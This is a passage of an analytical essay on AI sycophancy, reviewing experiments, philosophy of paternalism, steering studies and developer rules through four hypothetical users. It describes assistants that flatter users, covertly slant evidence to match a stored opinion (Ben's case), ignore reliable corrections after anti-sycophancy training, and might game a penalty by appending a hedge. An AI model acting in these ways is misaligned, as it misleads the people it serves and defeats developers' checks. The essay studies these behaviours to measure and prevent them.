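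The selected evidence has also made Ben's view harder to correct. He now needs to see about eight fairly chosen projects, four of each kind, before he thinks the false hypothesis is probably wrong.

The experiment used a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. A chatbot showed 557 people the sequence 2-4-6 and asked them to find the rule behind it. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but a natural first guess is narrower, such as even numbers going up by two. In each of three rounds, participants stated a rule and rated how likely it was to be correct, from 0 to 100. Between rounds, the chatbot showed them a new sequence.

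| How the chatbot chose new sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions about sequences (ordinary GPT-5.1) | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| To break the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| At random from even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |

The ordinary model did about as badly as the one told to confirm people's guesses. A fifth chatbot was told to praise participants but given no instructions about sequences, and 11.8 percent of its users found the right rule, so praise seems to have mattered less than the choice of sequences here too. Random sequences also did better than deliberate counterexamples, so making an agreeable assistant argumentative may not be the best fix.

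In the random condition, 16.1 percent of participants gave no final rating, against 1.8 percent of those who saw confirming sequences. This difference can't explain the result, because average confidence would have fallen by about 46 points even if all the missing people had gained ten. A more serious limitation is that participants could change their rule between rounds, so the ratings measure confidence in their current rule, not how firmly they held on to one idea. The study also used a number puzzle, so it didn't test views that people have cared about for years.

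### Affirming, neutral and challenging assistants

*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) included a neutral assistant, which the earlier advice experiments lacked. This assistant offered several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. For three weeks, 1,364 Americans either discussed personal matters every other day with an affirming, neutral or challenging AI, or used none.

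People with the affirming AI felt more certain of their perspectives than people with the challenging one, but not significantly more than people with the neutral one. Their certainty stayed flat or declined slightly over the three weeks. The affirming AI had no detectable effect on their intellectual humility compared with the neutral one (a difference of 0.01 standard deviations). In a further experiment with 1,099 people, discussing a conflict with an affirming AI did not make people blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than discussing it with a neutral one. Much of the gap that Cheng and colleagues found may therefore come from the disapproving AI giving people doubts they would not otherwise have had.

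Affirmation did affect how people saw their friends and families. Participants with the affirming AI became nearly as inclined to take a problem to it as to people close to them. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives than the neutral group (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), though they spent no less time with others. This could indirectly affect how easily people change their views, since friends are often the ones who tell us we are wrong, but the study didn't test this. Its chatbots also forgot each conversation when it ended, so they couldn't have done what Ben's assistant does.

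Conlon and Schwardmann have the strongest evidence that ordinary agreement from an AI does not make views harder to change. They gave 1,500 people decisions from a set of 30, including how to invest, how much to share with a stranger and which policies to support. Participants said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone or after chatting with an AI. The AI was either an ordinary one or one instructed to be more sycophantic.

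The ordinary AI offered 63 percent more arguments for a participant's leaning than against it. Yet people who started out leaning in opposite directions ended up closer together than those who decided alone, by 0.22 of a standard deviation. Accuracy also improved on questions with right answers. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82 percent expected the AI to push people apart. The extra-sycophantic version weakened the convergence, but it didn't drive people further apart than having no chat at all.

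The slant explains less than it seems to, because even with 63 percent more supporting than opposing arguments, roughly 38 in every 100 were opposing. A participant who had thought of none of those came away better informed. Conlon and Schwardmann also suggest that people expect some flattery from an AI and discount it. Infrequent users, who may discount it less, converged less. In the number puzzle, by contrast, participants with a confirming chatbot saw nothing that contradicted them and had no reason to suspect the chatbot.

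These participants had first seen each problem only minutes earlier, so their leanings could hardly be called considered views. Still, the contrast between the two experiments suggests that an assistant may do little harm by agreeing warmly if it also mentions the other side, but can mislead even a careful person if it leaves the other side out, as Ben's assistant nearly does.

Ben's assistant may prevent a change of view that would otherwise have happened over a year. An experiment lasting half an hour, or three weeks on a changing list of personal topics, is poorly suited to detecting that. This is another reason not to take "no more certain than the neutral group" as showing that an assistant's agreement is harmless.

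### What contradiction does

If agreement sometimes makes views harder to change, disagreement might make them easier to change. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) asked 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans to choose a political issue and write down their position. A chatbot then posed as a member of their own party or the other party, and either agreed or disagreed with them for up to four exchanges.

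Compared with hearing agreement from their own side, hearing it from an opponent reduced the gap in participants' warmth toward the two parties by 11 percent of its starting level, and hearing disagreement from their own side reduced it by about 7 percent. Participants enjoyed these surprising conversations less. Their positions on the issue did not detectably change in any condition.

In that study, contradiction didn't make people more open, even when it came from a chatbot playing someone on their own side. Agreement from their own side didn't leave people more extreme than disagreement did, although the experiments on gun control and abortion would lead one to expect that it would. The conversations were short, and a chatbot playing a partisan differs from an assistant that people trust with practical tasks such as tax forms. When 1,627 of the participants answered a follow-up survey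 at least four weeks later, nearly all the effects had gone, but those whose own side had disagreed with them still thought their party stood further from them on the issue.

Contradicting people can also strengthen their original views, at least in one exploratory study. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), 336 people rated whether the United States should spend more or less on defence, talked to a chatbot, and rated it again. The chatbots gave the same facts but framed them to favour lower spending, higher spending, or neither. On average, people moved in the direction of the framing. But a third of conservatives resisted the chatbot that favoured cuts, and over half of liberals resisted the one that favoured increases. Some of those who resisted became more committed to their original preference.

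The researchers report resistance where the chatbot's values clashed with the person's. This doesn't prove that people with extreme views become more entrenched when someone contradicts them, since a mild liberal can find an argument as alien as a strong liberal does. The study covered one topic, and the analysis left out 178 of the 514 people recruited because they dropped out or didn't finish. People whom a chatbot annoyed may have been more likely to leave. Wise and colleagues themselves cite large replications in which factual corrections rarely backfired, and in the experiments by Rathje and colleagues, the disagreeable chatbots lowered certainty on average.

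*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) comes closest to testing plain honesty. In the study, 200 people discussed a four-day working week, plastic bans and content moderation, each with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. An "objective" version was instructed to judge claims on their merits, an ordinary one had no special instructions, and two were sycophantic to different degrees. People changed their opinion ratings in about 37 percent of discussions whichever version they had. Confidence fell in 13.9 percent of discussions with the objective version and 3.6 percent of those with the ordinary one, though the evidence for an overall difference between the four versions was borderline after correction for multiple tests. Making the ordinary version more sycophantic had no clear effect on opinions or confidence, perhaps because it already sided with users' stated views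 on 72 to 80 percent of benchmark questions.

### What users' approval shows

Participants in most of these studies liked the agreeable assistants. Cheng and colleagues found that people rated affirming replies 9 to 15 percent higher in quality and were 13 percent more inclined to return. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three styles without labels, 54.6 percent chose to continue with the affirming one, and they tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. People who chose the challenging one were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

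Naveed and Fain call this problem an *accuracy-approval gap*. When simulated users kept pressing for a wrong answer, the objective version of the assistant ended up right on 81.9 percent of questions, the ordinary version on 59.6 percent and the most sycophantic on 8.7 percent. Yet participants rated the objective version lower than the ordinary one for respect, satisfaction and trust, by 0.5 to 0.8 points out of 5. The ratings came from discussions of opinion and the accuracy scores from separate tests, so the results don't show that participants knowingly preferred wrong answers. The instructions also didn't separate disagreement from a cold tone, so a politer objective assistant might have been rated higher.

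Sharma and colleagues found a similar pattern in real use. In the Claude conversations they studied, from one week in December 2025, users gave higher approval ratings to interactions with more potential to distort their beliefs, values or actions. The subject of the conversation may account for some of this. Software development made up about 40 percent of use and carried minimal risk, while the risky conversations were more often personal, and people may be more grateful for help with personal problems than for help with code. The researchers estimate that an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort someone's picture of reality, and about 300,000 involving a severely vulnerable user.

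People like agreement only up to a point. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra-sycophantic AI less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. In an experiment with 224 people, Sun and Wang (2025) found that a friendly assistant seemed less authentic and was trusted less when it also agreed with the user. People may want about as much agreement as they now get.

All of these ratings measure momentary approval, which is how someone feels during an exchange or just after it. This falls short of reflective endorsement because participants mostly didn't know how slanted the assistant was. Someone who approves of an adviser because it seems impartial has not approved of being agreed with. Rathje and colleagues found that people saw the agreeable chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. Cheng and colleagues' participants often called the affirming AI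 "objective" or "fair", and affirmation had a stronger effect on those who thought their adviser was objective.

Ratings given in the moment would also rank Ben's case above Ana's, the same mistake as a verdict taken during her dinner. A developer who trained an AI on those ratings would discourage the help Ana asked for and encourage the slant Ben doesn't know about.

### Warnings before a conversation

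*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) comes closest to testing whether telling people about an AI's sycophancy reduces its influence. Researchers recruited 2,800 people, who discussed a dispute from their own lives with a sycophantic AI. Above the chat, participants saw either no label, a notice that the chatbot was not human, a warning about sycophancy, or that warning with a statement of the harm sycophancy does. The warnings changed what people thought of the chatbot, but not its influence on how right they felt or how willing they were to repair things.

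Warnings seem to work better against an AI that is trying to change someone's mind. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) describes experiments in which some participants read a general warning before a conversation in which an AI argued against their position. In one study, a further group also learned the AI's specific motives. The researchers report that the intervention helped protect people against persuasion. One possible explanation is that people who expect persuasion can watch for it, whereas people who hear their own opinion back see no attempt to persuade them.

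Neither experiment tested whether people still approved after being shown afterwards which facts their chatbot had left out. A banner only warns people of what a chatbot may do.

### An experiment that could separate Ana from Ben

The studies also never gave people strong new evidence from an independent source after an assistant had agreed with them for a while, to test whether they accepted it less readily than people who had used a neutral assistant. Few studies followed people beyond the day of the conversation. Kim and colleagues followed up after a month, and Ibrahim and colleagues tracked people through three weeks of use, but neither study tested whether an agreeing assistant had made a particular opinion more durable.

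A better experiment would begin by asking people about a view they hold and whether they would like help in keeping to it. Those who say yes probably differ from those who say no, so comparing the two groups directly wouldn't isolate the effect of the help, and each group needs its own control. Among those who say yes, half would get reminders straight away and half would wait. Among those who say no, half would get an assistant that picks evidence to match their opinion without telling them, and half would get an even-handed one.

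After a month, all participants would state their view again. They would then read a strong and a weak argument for each side, from a source unconnected with the assistant, and choose more articles from a mixed list. Finally, the researchers would tell participants what their assistant had done, show them anything it had left out, and ask separately whether they approved of their view and of the assistant's method. The researchers would ask again some weeks later, when participants no longer had the assistant. Some participants should skip the middle rounds, because the choice-blindness experiments suggest that explaining a position can strengthen it.

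| Measure, compared with the person's own control group | Support, as with Ana | Entrenchment, as with Ben |
|---|---|---|
| View after a month | As firm or firmer | As firm or firmer |
| Movement after a strong opposing argument | About the same | Larger if he had only missed the evidence, smaller if he has learned to dismiss it |
| Movement after a weak opposing argument | About the same | About the same, or smaller |
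| Opposing articles chosen | About as many | Fewer, if he has come to distrust that side |
| Approval of the method after disclosure | High | Low, even if he keeps the view |

The second row is the only one that existing studies can't fill in, and it shows why a single score for open-mindedness would be inadequate. If Ben's assistant only hid the comparison with deaths from coal, he might change his view more than his control group when he finally read it, because they had already read it weeks before.

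Three weeks of affirmation had effects of about a fifth of a standard deviation. Detecting a difference that small takes roughly 400 people in each group, and if about 82 percent came back, as in the study of partisan chatbots, researchers would have to recruit around 1,900 in total. They would also have to mislead a quarter of them for a month. An ethics board would probably allow that only on minor questions, and only if participants received the missing evidence at the end. Opinions on minor questions may not change in the same way as a long-held commitment, such as ten years of vegetarianism.

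## Whether entrenchment can be penalised without penalising ordinary agreement

Developers may not want to wait for such an experiment. If an assistant's agreement can entrench people's views, developers could train it to agree less. That might improve Ben's assistant, but it could make the other three people's assistants worse.

One reason to leave agreement alone is that much of what people tell an assistant is true or reasonable. Someone who says that the Earth is round loses nothing by hearing "yes". Dev can also learn from a "yes" as long as the assistant would have said "no" to the opposite claim, and an assistant that limits how often it agrees makes both answers less informative. The experiments give some support too, since people who talked to an ordinary, fairly agreeable AI ended up closer together than people who decided alone. Telling an assistant what you think also isn't the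 same as asking it to examine your thinking.

This is persuasive about saying yes, but less so about choosing evidence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who developed the idea of "nudging" people towards better choices, argued that any arrangement of options makes some more likely to be chosen, so somebody has to choose one. An assistant can keep an objection to itself, but it can't answer Ben's question about the reactor without putting some facts first and leaving others out.

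### Objecting for someone's own good

The philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguished soft from hard paternalism. On the soft view, when people aren't acting fully voluntarily, others may give them information or point out a flaw in their reasoning, but must respect what they then choose. Mill's example is a man about to cross a damaged bridge. A soft paternalist would stop him long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage, whereas a hard paternalist might keep holding him even if he does. *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* connects Feinberg's opposition to hard paternalism with his belief in personal sovereignty.

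Soft paternalism would allow Ben's assistant to tell him how it has been selecting his evidence and show him what he missed, since he can hardly be keeping his view knowingly without this information. If he still opposes nuclear power after that, the assistant should not press him further. Chloe already knows that she asked for one side. Dev may know very little about vaccines, but his belief isn't leading him into any danger.

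Tsai (2014), in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism*, thinks that giving someone reasons can be paternalistic, even though a person like Chloe can ignore them. This happens when the reasons are given out of distrust of her ability to weigh the evidence about her own good, convey that distrust, and intrude on something that is hers to decide. Tsai would say that a friend who explains compound interest to an accountant before she signs her own mortgage can insult her, even if the reasons are excellent. Mill, by contrast, listed reasoning, persuading and entreating among the permissible ways to influence people. Cholbi (2016) notes that this suggests paternalism consists in influencing people by less than rational means.

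*Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect*, a comment on his paper, accepts that such persuasion can be wrong, but argues that this is because it goes against the person's will. This account is easier to apply to assistants because it doesn't require finding a motive. A training rule that adds an objection to every answer doesn't reflect a low opinion of Chloe in particular, but it does override what she asked for.

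Holding back can be disrespectful too. Galley (2026) argues in *The Ethics of Persuasion* that trying to persuade people on moral matters is an essential way of recognising them as rational, and that we have some duty not to give up on it out of distrust. If Chloe asked her assistant what it thought of her argument, and it praised the argument because it assumed believers can't take criticism, that would insult her at least as much as an objection would.

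Alvin Goldman, in 1991, and Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij, in a 2013 book, defended *epistemic paternalism*, which they define as interfering with how people inquire, without consulting them, so that they end up with better beliefs. Judges do this when they keep evidence from jurors who would probably give it too much weight. Ahlstrom-Vij argues that people are too confident in their own judgement to correct their biases unaided. Bondy (2024) thinks that if rational persuasion is ever paternalistic, it is a form of epistemic paternalism.

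This defence does not easily extend to an assistant that rebalances Ben's evidence without telling him. A judge controls what jurors hear in one trial, under published rules, and the jurors are deciding somebody else's case, whereas an assistant may advise millions of people about everything, including their own lives. Goldman thought that the power of the person in control, the scope of that control and the rights of citizens all matter. *A puzzle of epistemic paternalism*, which discusses censorship during the Covid-19 pandemic, observes that the governments and technology companies powerful enough to practise epistemic paternalism on a large scale seem the least suited to having that power.

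Joshi (2025), in *Science Communication, Paternalism, and Spillovers*, adds that pieces of evidence interact, so interfering with one belief can distort others. Suppose an assistant hid all reports of vaccine side effects from Dev to keep him from believing that vaccines cause autism. He would still be right about autism, but he would be misinformed about side effects and might then distrust an honest doctor who mentioned them. Joshi concludes that a justified paternalist would need an exceptionally strong grasp of the evidence, which people can rarely achieve. In Ben's case, the assistant also has the simpler option of consulting him, which isn't paternalistic in this sense.

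### An objection that comes from training

Suppose developers penalise agreement, and Dev's assistant replies that some people see the matter differently and that he should keep an open mind. Although both remarks are harmless in themselves, Dev will reasonably assume that the assistant raises doubts when there is reason to doubt. He will then become less sure that vaccines don't cause autism, merely because of how the company trained the assistant. If he had said that vaccines *do* cause autism, the same penalty would have pushed the assistant to defend them. Like a sycophantic assistant, it would base its answer on what the user said first rather than on the merits.

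If Chloe's reply to the problem of suffering has a well-known weakness, she would probably want to hear about it before a critic brings it up. But an assistant that objects just to avoid agreeing will do so however good her reply is, so she learns nothing about her argument from the objection. She may start skipping the last paragraph of every answer and miss an objection she needed to hear.

### Most flags could be mistaken

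Developers could try to spare Chloe and Dev by penalising agreement only when a detector finds entrenchment. Suppose, for illustration, that 50 of 1,000 people whose views stayed the same over a year were entrenched, and that the detector is right 90 percent of the time about entrenched and unentrenched people alike. It would flag 45 of the 50, but also 95 of the other 950, so about two in three of its 140 flags would be mistaken.

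The result depends heavily on how common entrenchment is.

| Entrenched people per 1,000 | Correct flags | Mistaken flags | Share of flags that are mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 99.9 | 99% |
| 10 | 9 | 99 | 92% |
| 50 | 45 | 95 | 68% |
| 100 | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 500 | 450 | 50 | 10% |

Nobody knows which row is realistic. Sharma and colleagues found severe potential for distorted beliefs in fewer than one conversation in 1,000, but one person can have hundreds of conversations in a year.

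With 50 entrenched people, a detector that still caught 45 of them could wrongly flag only 5 of the other 950 for nine in ten of its flags to be right. That is an error rate of about half a percent, which seems hopeless for a detector that has to distinguish Ana from Ben by reading what they write. If the 140 people flagged by the original detector were checked by a second one of the same quality, about 40 correct flags and 10 mistaken ones would remain, as long as the two detectors' errors were independent. But two detectors that both read Chloe's messages would probably make the same mistake about her.

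The harm these mistakes do depends on what happens after a flag. If someone checks how the assistant has been choosing evidence, the 95 people may never notice. If the assistant responds with a rebuttal, it argues needlessly with 95 people to reach 45. And if the flag lowers the assistant's reward in training, about two thirds of the penalties will be for conversations in which it was treating the person properly.

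### Testing both sides of a question

Testing the assistant avoids some of these errors, because testers can change the user's stated view and see whether the answer changes. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) does this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model. The user states one position on a topic in one conversation and the opposite position in another.

The model agreed with users who said that cats are better than dogs and with users who said the opposite, which looks sycophantic. It also agreed 90 percent of the time with users who said that books are better than films, but it disagreed about as often with users who preferred films. It favoured books whatever the user thought, so it was expressing a stable opinion. A test that presents only one side can't distinguish these two patterns.

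Buchan then tried to remove the sycophancy by *activation steering*, which changes a model's internal activity while it writes. He averaged the activity that preceded agreement and the activity that preceded disagreement, and pushed the model from the first towards the second. Agreement fell by 89 percent on topics where the model had agreed with people whichever side they took. But it also fell by 14 percent on correct statements that the model had agreed with about as often before steering. It fell by 20 percent across all the well-established facts in the test, including Dev's, that vaccines don't cause autism. Testing only the false versions of these facts would have hidden this drop, because the model almost never agreed with claims such as "the Earth is flat" even before steering.

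A 14 percent fall takes agreement with true statements from about 96 percent to about 82 percent. Suppose the model rejects 95 percent of false statements both before and after the fall. Before it, the model wrongly rejects 4 percent of true statements, so it is about 24 times as likely to say "no" when the user is wrong as when the user is right. Afterwards it wrongly rejects 18 percent and is only about 5 times as likely to do so, which would give users good reason to take its corrections less seriously.

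The sycophancy also depended on the prompt, appearing when the model was told to be a friend having a casual conversation. With a neutral prompt, agreement on the sycophantic topics was 5 percent before steering, so there was little to remove. Yet the same steering at a lower strength cut agreement with correct statements from 100 to 70 percent. These results come from one small model and one fairly crude method, and on a second model the steering barely reduced sycophancy.

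### Whether a model treats the two kinds of agreement differently

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) had more success in separating the two. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, they gave models simple questions that the models could already answer, along with a user's right or wrong suggestion. A model that agrees with a user that 18 − 12 is 5 is being sycophantic, whereas its agreement that the answer is 6 is genuine. The two kinds of agreement looked almost identical in the early layers of the network, but they diverged in later layers, and the researchers could change one with little effect on the other. In the largest of the three models they steered, pushing along the direction for sycophantic agreement changed the rate of that behaviour by an average of 16.6 percentage points, while the most affected of the other behaviours changed by 1.0. The researchers also found a separate direction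 for praise.

The labels may explain part of the difference from Buchan's result. Buchan's direction contrasted all agreement with all disagreement, so it unsurprisingly weakened both sycophantic and genuine agreement. Vennemeyer and colleagues separated the two kinds beforehand, using questions with known answers. Buchan also found that the two kinds occupied different regions of the model's internal activity, but his sycophantic examples mostly concerned taste and his genuine ones concerned facts, so the separation may reflect that difference in subject.

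Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, looked for where a user's opinion enters a model's processing. They studied science questions that a model answered correctly until the user suggested a wrong answer. In a 32-layer model, the opinion began to have an effect around layer 12, while the model retrieved its answer from layer 17 onwards. A small set of *attention heads*, the components that carry information between parts of a text, brought the opinion in. Switching off these heads removed most of the sycophantic agreement and left accuracy nearly unchanged on questions where the user gave no opinion. When the user only asked "Are you sure?", a different set of heads was responsible.

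But a model can keep its accuracy on such questions and still become worse at learning from people. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) removed a tiny set of weights that supported sycophancy. Standard benchmark scores stayed largely intact, but the models also became less likely to accept corrections from reliable sources.

Finding a difference inside a model also doesn't guarantee that anyone can use it. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) prompted a model to agree for three different reasons, such as avoiding conflict or winning approval. The replies looked so alike that a text classifier was right only 58 percent of the time, while the model's internal activity separated the three types of agreement perfectly. Yet deleting the directions in that activity that marked each type hardly changed the model's behaviour.

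### Assistants that stop listening

Shapira and colleagues also measured how four commercial models respond to suggestions. They added a suggested answer to multiple-choice questions, attributing it either to the user or to a source described as trustworthy, such as a textbook. The suggestion was correct for half of the questions, which were ones the model had first got wrong. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, so Opus 5 would rank far ahead on a test of sycophancy alone. But Opus 5 also adopted the trustworthy source's suggestion only 27 percent of the time, compared with 98 percent for Sonnet 5.

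Instructions against sycophancy had a similar effect within each model. Even instructions that mentioned only the user made the models less willing to accept what reliable sources said. The researchers suggest that this form of sycophancy comes more from giving an unsupported claim too much weight than from trying to please anyone. Telling the models that only an independent grader would see their answers made little difference, which supports this view.

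Training can cause the same problem. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, trained four small open models to keep a correct answer when a user objected without giving a reason. In the worst case, on a fact-checking task, one model's rate of giving in to such objections fell by 33 percentage points, but its rate of correcting its mistakes when shown good evidence fell by about 50 points. Training the models on both skills at once helped, but in 7 of the 16 combinations of model and task, the two skills still didn't improve together.

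An earlier study, *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025), tested models on 1,000 questions they had got wrong, with a user tentatively suggesting the right answer. Models fine-tuned on anti-sycophancy examples accepted the right answer only 27 to 47 percent of the time. Models trained to reason about what the user said accepted it 65 to 80 percent of the time and still resisted false suggestions well.

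Reasoning seems to matter in newer work too. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) finds that when a model has no space to finish reasoning, giving in and correcting itself behave like one tendency to change the answer, so suppressing one suppresses the other. With enough space, they become separate tendencies, and self-correction has the larger effect. Questioning a model can then do more good than harm. Suppose a model gets 80 questions out of 100 right and a user questions every answer. If the model abandons 10 percent of its right answers and fixes half of its wrong ones, it loses 8 right answers and gains 10. A developer who considered only the 8 lost answers would train the model to be stubborn.

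This kind of stubbornness would be bad for Ben. If he came back with a good article about deaths from coal and his assistant gave it little weight because he was the one who brought it, a measure against sycophancy would have helped to entrench his view.

### Penalising how an assistant supports a view

*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) defines sycophancy in a way that excludes ordinary agreement. A reply is sycophantic only if the user has expressed or implied something such as a belief or preference, the reply moves towards it, and this makes the reply's facts, reasoning, caution or coverage of relevant alternatives worse. Warmth and genuine agreement don't meet the third condition, so Dev's assistant isn't sycophantic under this definition. Ben's assistant meets all three conditions because it leaves out relevant alternatives to suit him, even though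 every sentence it writes may be true. Li and colleagues have tried the definition on only 48 examples so far.

Their third condition suggests that developers could avoid penalising ordinary agreement altogether by penalising the means an assistant uses, such as slanting the evidence, making false claims or teaching people to dismiss critics they haven't heard. Developers can look for these in what the assistant writes, without deciding whether a particular user is entrenched.

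Leaving things out can't be an offence in itself, since Dev's assistant rightly leaves out hundreds of worthless videos. Ben's assistant is at fault because its selection depends on his opinion and he never asked for this.

| Person | Would someone with the opposite view get the same evidence? | Did the person ask for this selection? | Penalty for slanted evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | No | Yes | No |
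| Ben | No | No | Yes |
| Chloe | No | Yes | No |
| Dev | Yes | No, and he doesn't need to | No |

Testing both sides answers the question in the second column, but developers who used it alone would wrongly penalise Ana's and Chloe's assistants. On that test, an assistant that defends faith for Chloe and atheism for an atheist looks the same as one that agrees with both cat lovers and dog lovers, even though Chloe and the atheist each asked for a defence of their side.

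The rule gives the intended verdicts on the four cases partly because those cases suggested it, so it needs testing on harder variations. If Ana's assistant told her that one steak would make her ill, it should get a penalty for a false claim, even though she wanted help and the claim would serve her goal. She asked it to remind her of her own reasons, not to invent new ones. If Dev's assistant said that no scientist had ever suggested a link between vaccines and autism, that would also be false, and Dev being right about vaccines wouldn't excuse it. Chloe's assistant should also get a penalty if it dismissed her critics as angry people. In all three variations, the penalty is for what the assistant said, not for the person's view.

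Sycophantic agreement is harder to separate from genuine agreement when it concerns values, because most methods for telling them apart need a known correct answer. Vennemeyer and colleagues could classify agreement that 18 − 12 is 6 as genuine because the arithmetic is correct. There is no comparable way to check whether Ana should care about animals as much as she does.

Testing how an assistant responds to both sides of a conflict still helps here. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes earlier research in which 11 models affirmed whichever side of a moral conflict the user took in 48 percent of cases. If an assistant tells each of two quarrelling neighbours that the other is entirely to blame, it has misled at least one of them, and testers can see this without knowing who is right. But it may be correct to tell both that their annoyance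 is understandable.

An assistant can pass this test and still treat people badly. If it told every user that religion is irrational, it would be consistent but would not help Chloe. No one can say what a fair sample of arguments about God would contain, whereas engineers could at least list the main costs and risks of a reactor. Developers could check something more modest, such as whether thoughtful atheists recognise their own argument in the version the assistant gives Chloe, and whether believers recognise theirs in the version it gives an atheist.

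A penalty on means will also miss some entrenchment. Chloe might ask for a defence of her faith every day for a year and end up unable to take an objection seriously, even though each answer was honest. Preventing this would mean interfering with a practice she chose, so the arguments against paternalism apply in full. The least intrusive measure is probably to ask her occasionally whether she would like to see the other side, and to accept a "no".

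Assistants might also learn to avoid such a penalty by ending a slanted answer with a sentence noting that opinions differ. This is less likely to work if testers compare the evidence in the answers. Suppose they ask about the planned reactor, and 8 of the 10 facts in the answer count against it when the user opposes nuclear power, but only 3 of 10 do when the user supports it. The extra sentence doesn't change that gap. An assistant that showed each person mainly the other side's facts would produce a gap in the opposite direction, and it should disclose that selection too. The testers would need accounts with a history, because Ben's assistant slants its answers using an opinion it stored months ago, and without that history it might give everyone the same ten facts.

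## What developers' rules and tests ask of assistants

Some developers have written rules about how an assistant may influence people. Anthropic trains its Claude models on a document it calls a constitution, and OpenAI publishes a Model Spec describing how it wants its models to behave. Both companies draw on several of the positions described so far and admit that their models don't always behave as intended.

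### Anthropic's constitution

In *Claude's Constitution*, the current version of which Anthropic published on 21 January 2026, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) mostly explain what Claude should take into account and leave the decision to its judgement. They are wary of narrow rules because training a model to follow one can affect its whole character. A model trained always to recommend professional help, even when that isn't in the person's interest, might learn to care more about covering itself than about the person. Training an assistant to add an objection to every answer would carry a similar risk.

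Under the rule on reliance, Claude may let people depend on it in ways they "would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, but someone who has said they want to improve probably does. Ana's reminders clearly qualify because she asked for them. Ben relies on his assistant for evidence, and he would probably object if he knew how it chose that evidence. But his assistant has to predict what he would endorse from the same record of his opinions that it uses to slant his evidence.

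The honesty rules concern how Claude influences people, and they apply more directly to Ben's case. Claude should not create false impressions, even through technically true statements or selective emphasis. It also should not exploit people's psychological weaknesses or bypass their reasoning. Askell and colleagues suggest that if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, something has probably gone wrong. This test would catch a deliberate plan to keep Ben opposed to nuclear power, but it might miss a habit of picking facts he will find relevant, which an assistant could comfortably describe as helpful.

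Under other passages, Claude should encourage independent thinking and give balanced information on contested questions, but where the evidence is clear, it should say so plainly. It can therefore answer "yes" to Dev's question about vaccines without adding a paragraph about other points of view.

Askell and colleagues also distinguish a person's immediate desires from their final goals, which is roughly the difference between Ana's desire for a steak and her commitment to vegetarianism. They don't say that final goals should always take priority. In their example, a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with. Claude can voice its concerns, but it should then try to fix the bug the user's way. By analogy, it should remind Ana of her reasons for being vegetarian and, if she still wants the steak, help her order it. They want Claude to care about people's long-term flourishing "without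 being paternalistic or dishonest".

### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI relies more on explicit rules, each with a level of authority. The October 2025 version of its Model Spec lists five levels (OpenAI, 2025). Nobody can override "root" rules, and only OpenAI can change "system" rules. Below these come instructions from developers who build products on the model, then instructions from users, and finally "guidelines". The Spec's own defaults can belong to any of these levels. A user can override a user-level default only by saying so explicitly, but hints in the conversation or the user's history can override a guideline.

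According to Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the rules on objectivity and sycophancy were both user-level in the February 2025 version. Chloe can therefore set objectivity aside by asking for one side, but Ben's passing remarks about nuclear power can't, because they are only conversation history. OpenAI also promised in October 2025 that personalization in its own products would never override anything above guideline level.

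Under the 2025 rule on sycophancy, the facts in an answer should not depend on how the user phrases the question. The model may acknowledge a user's opinion, but it should not change its own position just to agree. The rule is partly about accuracy and partly about the means the assistant uses, and Ben's assistant breaks it whenever it chooses which facts to show him based on his opinion.

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values, including honesty and human agency. It added a default on supporting people's agency and guidance on using memories and other context, and removed most of its detailed advice on style (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). OpenAI kept the rule on objectivity, which describes the difference between Chloe and Ben almost exactly. Users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but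 the model should not infer that they want one from what it thinks they would like to hear (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026).

The new version also addresses what users would endorse on reflection, in passages quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026). OpenAI criticizes both models that aim for immediate approval and models that privately decide what someone "really" wants. The model should consider how a user might respond to relevant information or a chance to think. It can point out that the user may regret an angry email, or that a harder choice would better serve their "deeper commitments". But it should not treat its prediction of what a user might eventually decide as "a decision the user has already made".

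So the assistant may remind Ana of her commitment at the restaurant, but may not decide on her behalf that the real Ana is a vegetarian. It may show Ben the comparison with deaths from coal, but may not argue for the reactor on the assumption that a well-informed Ben would support it. OpenAI had already explained in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) why it doesn't want the model to judge people's instructions by OpenAI's own view of what is good. This rejects the idea that an outside standard should decide, at least for values.

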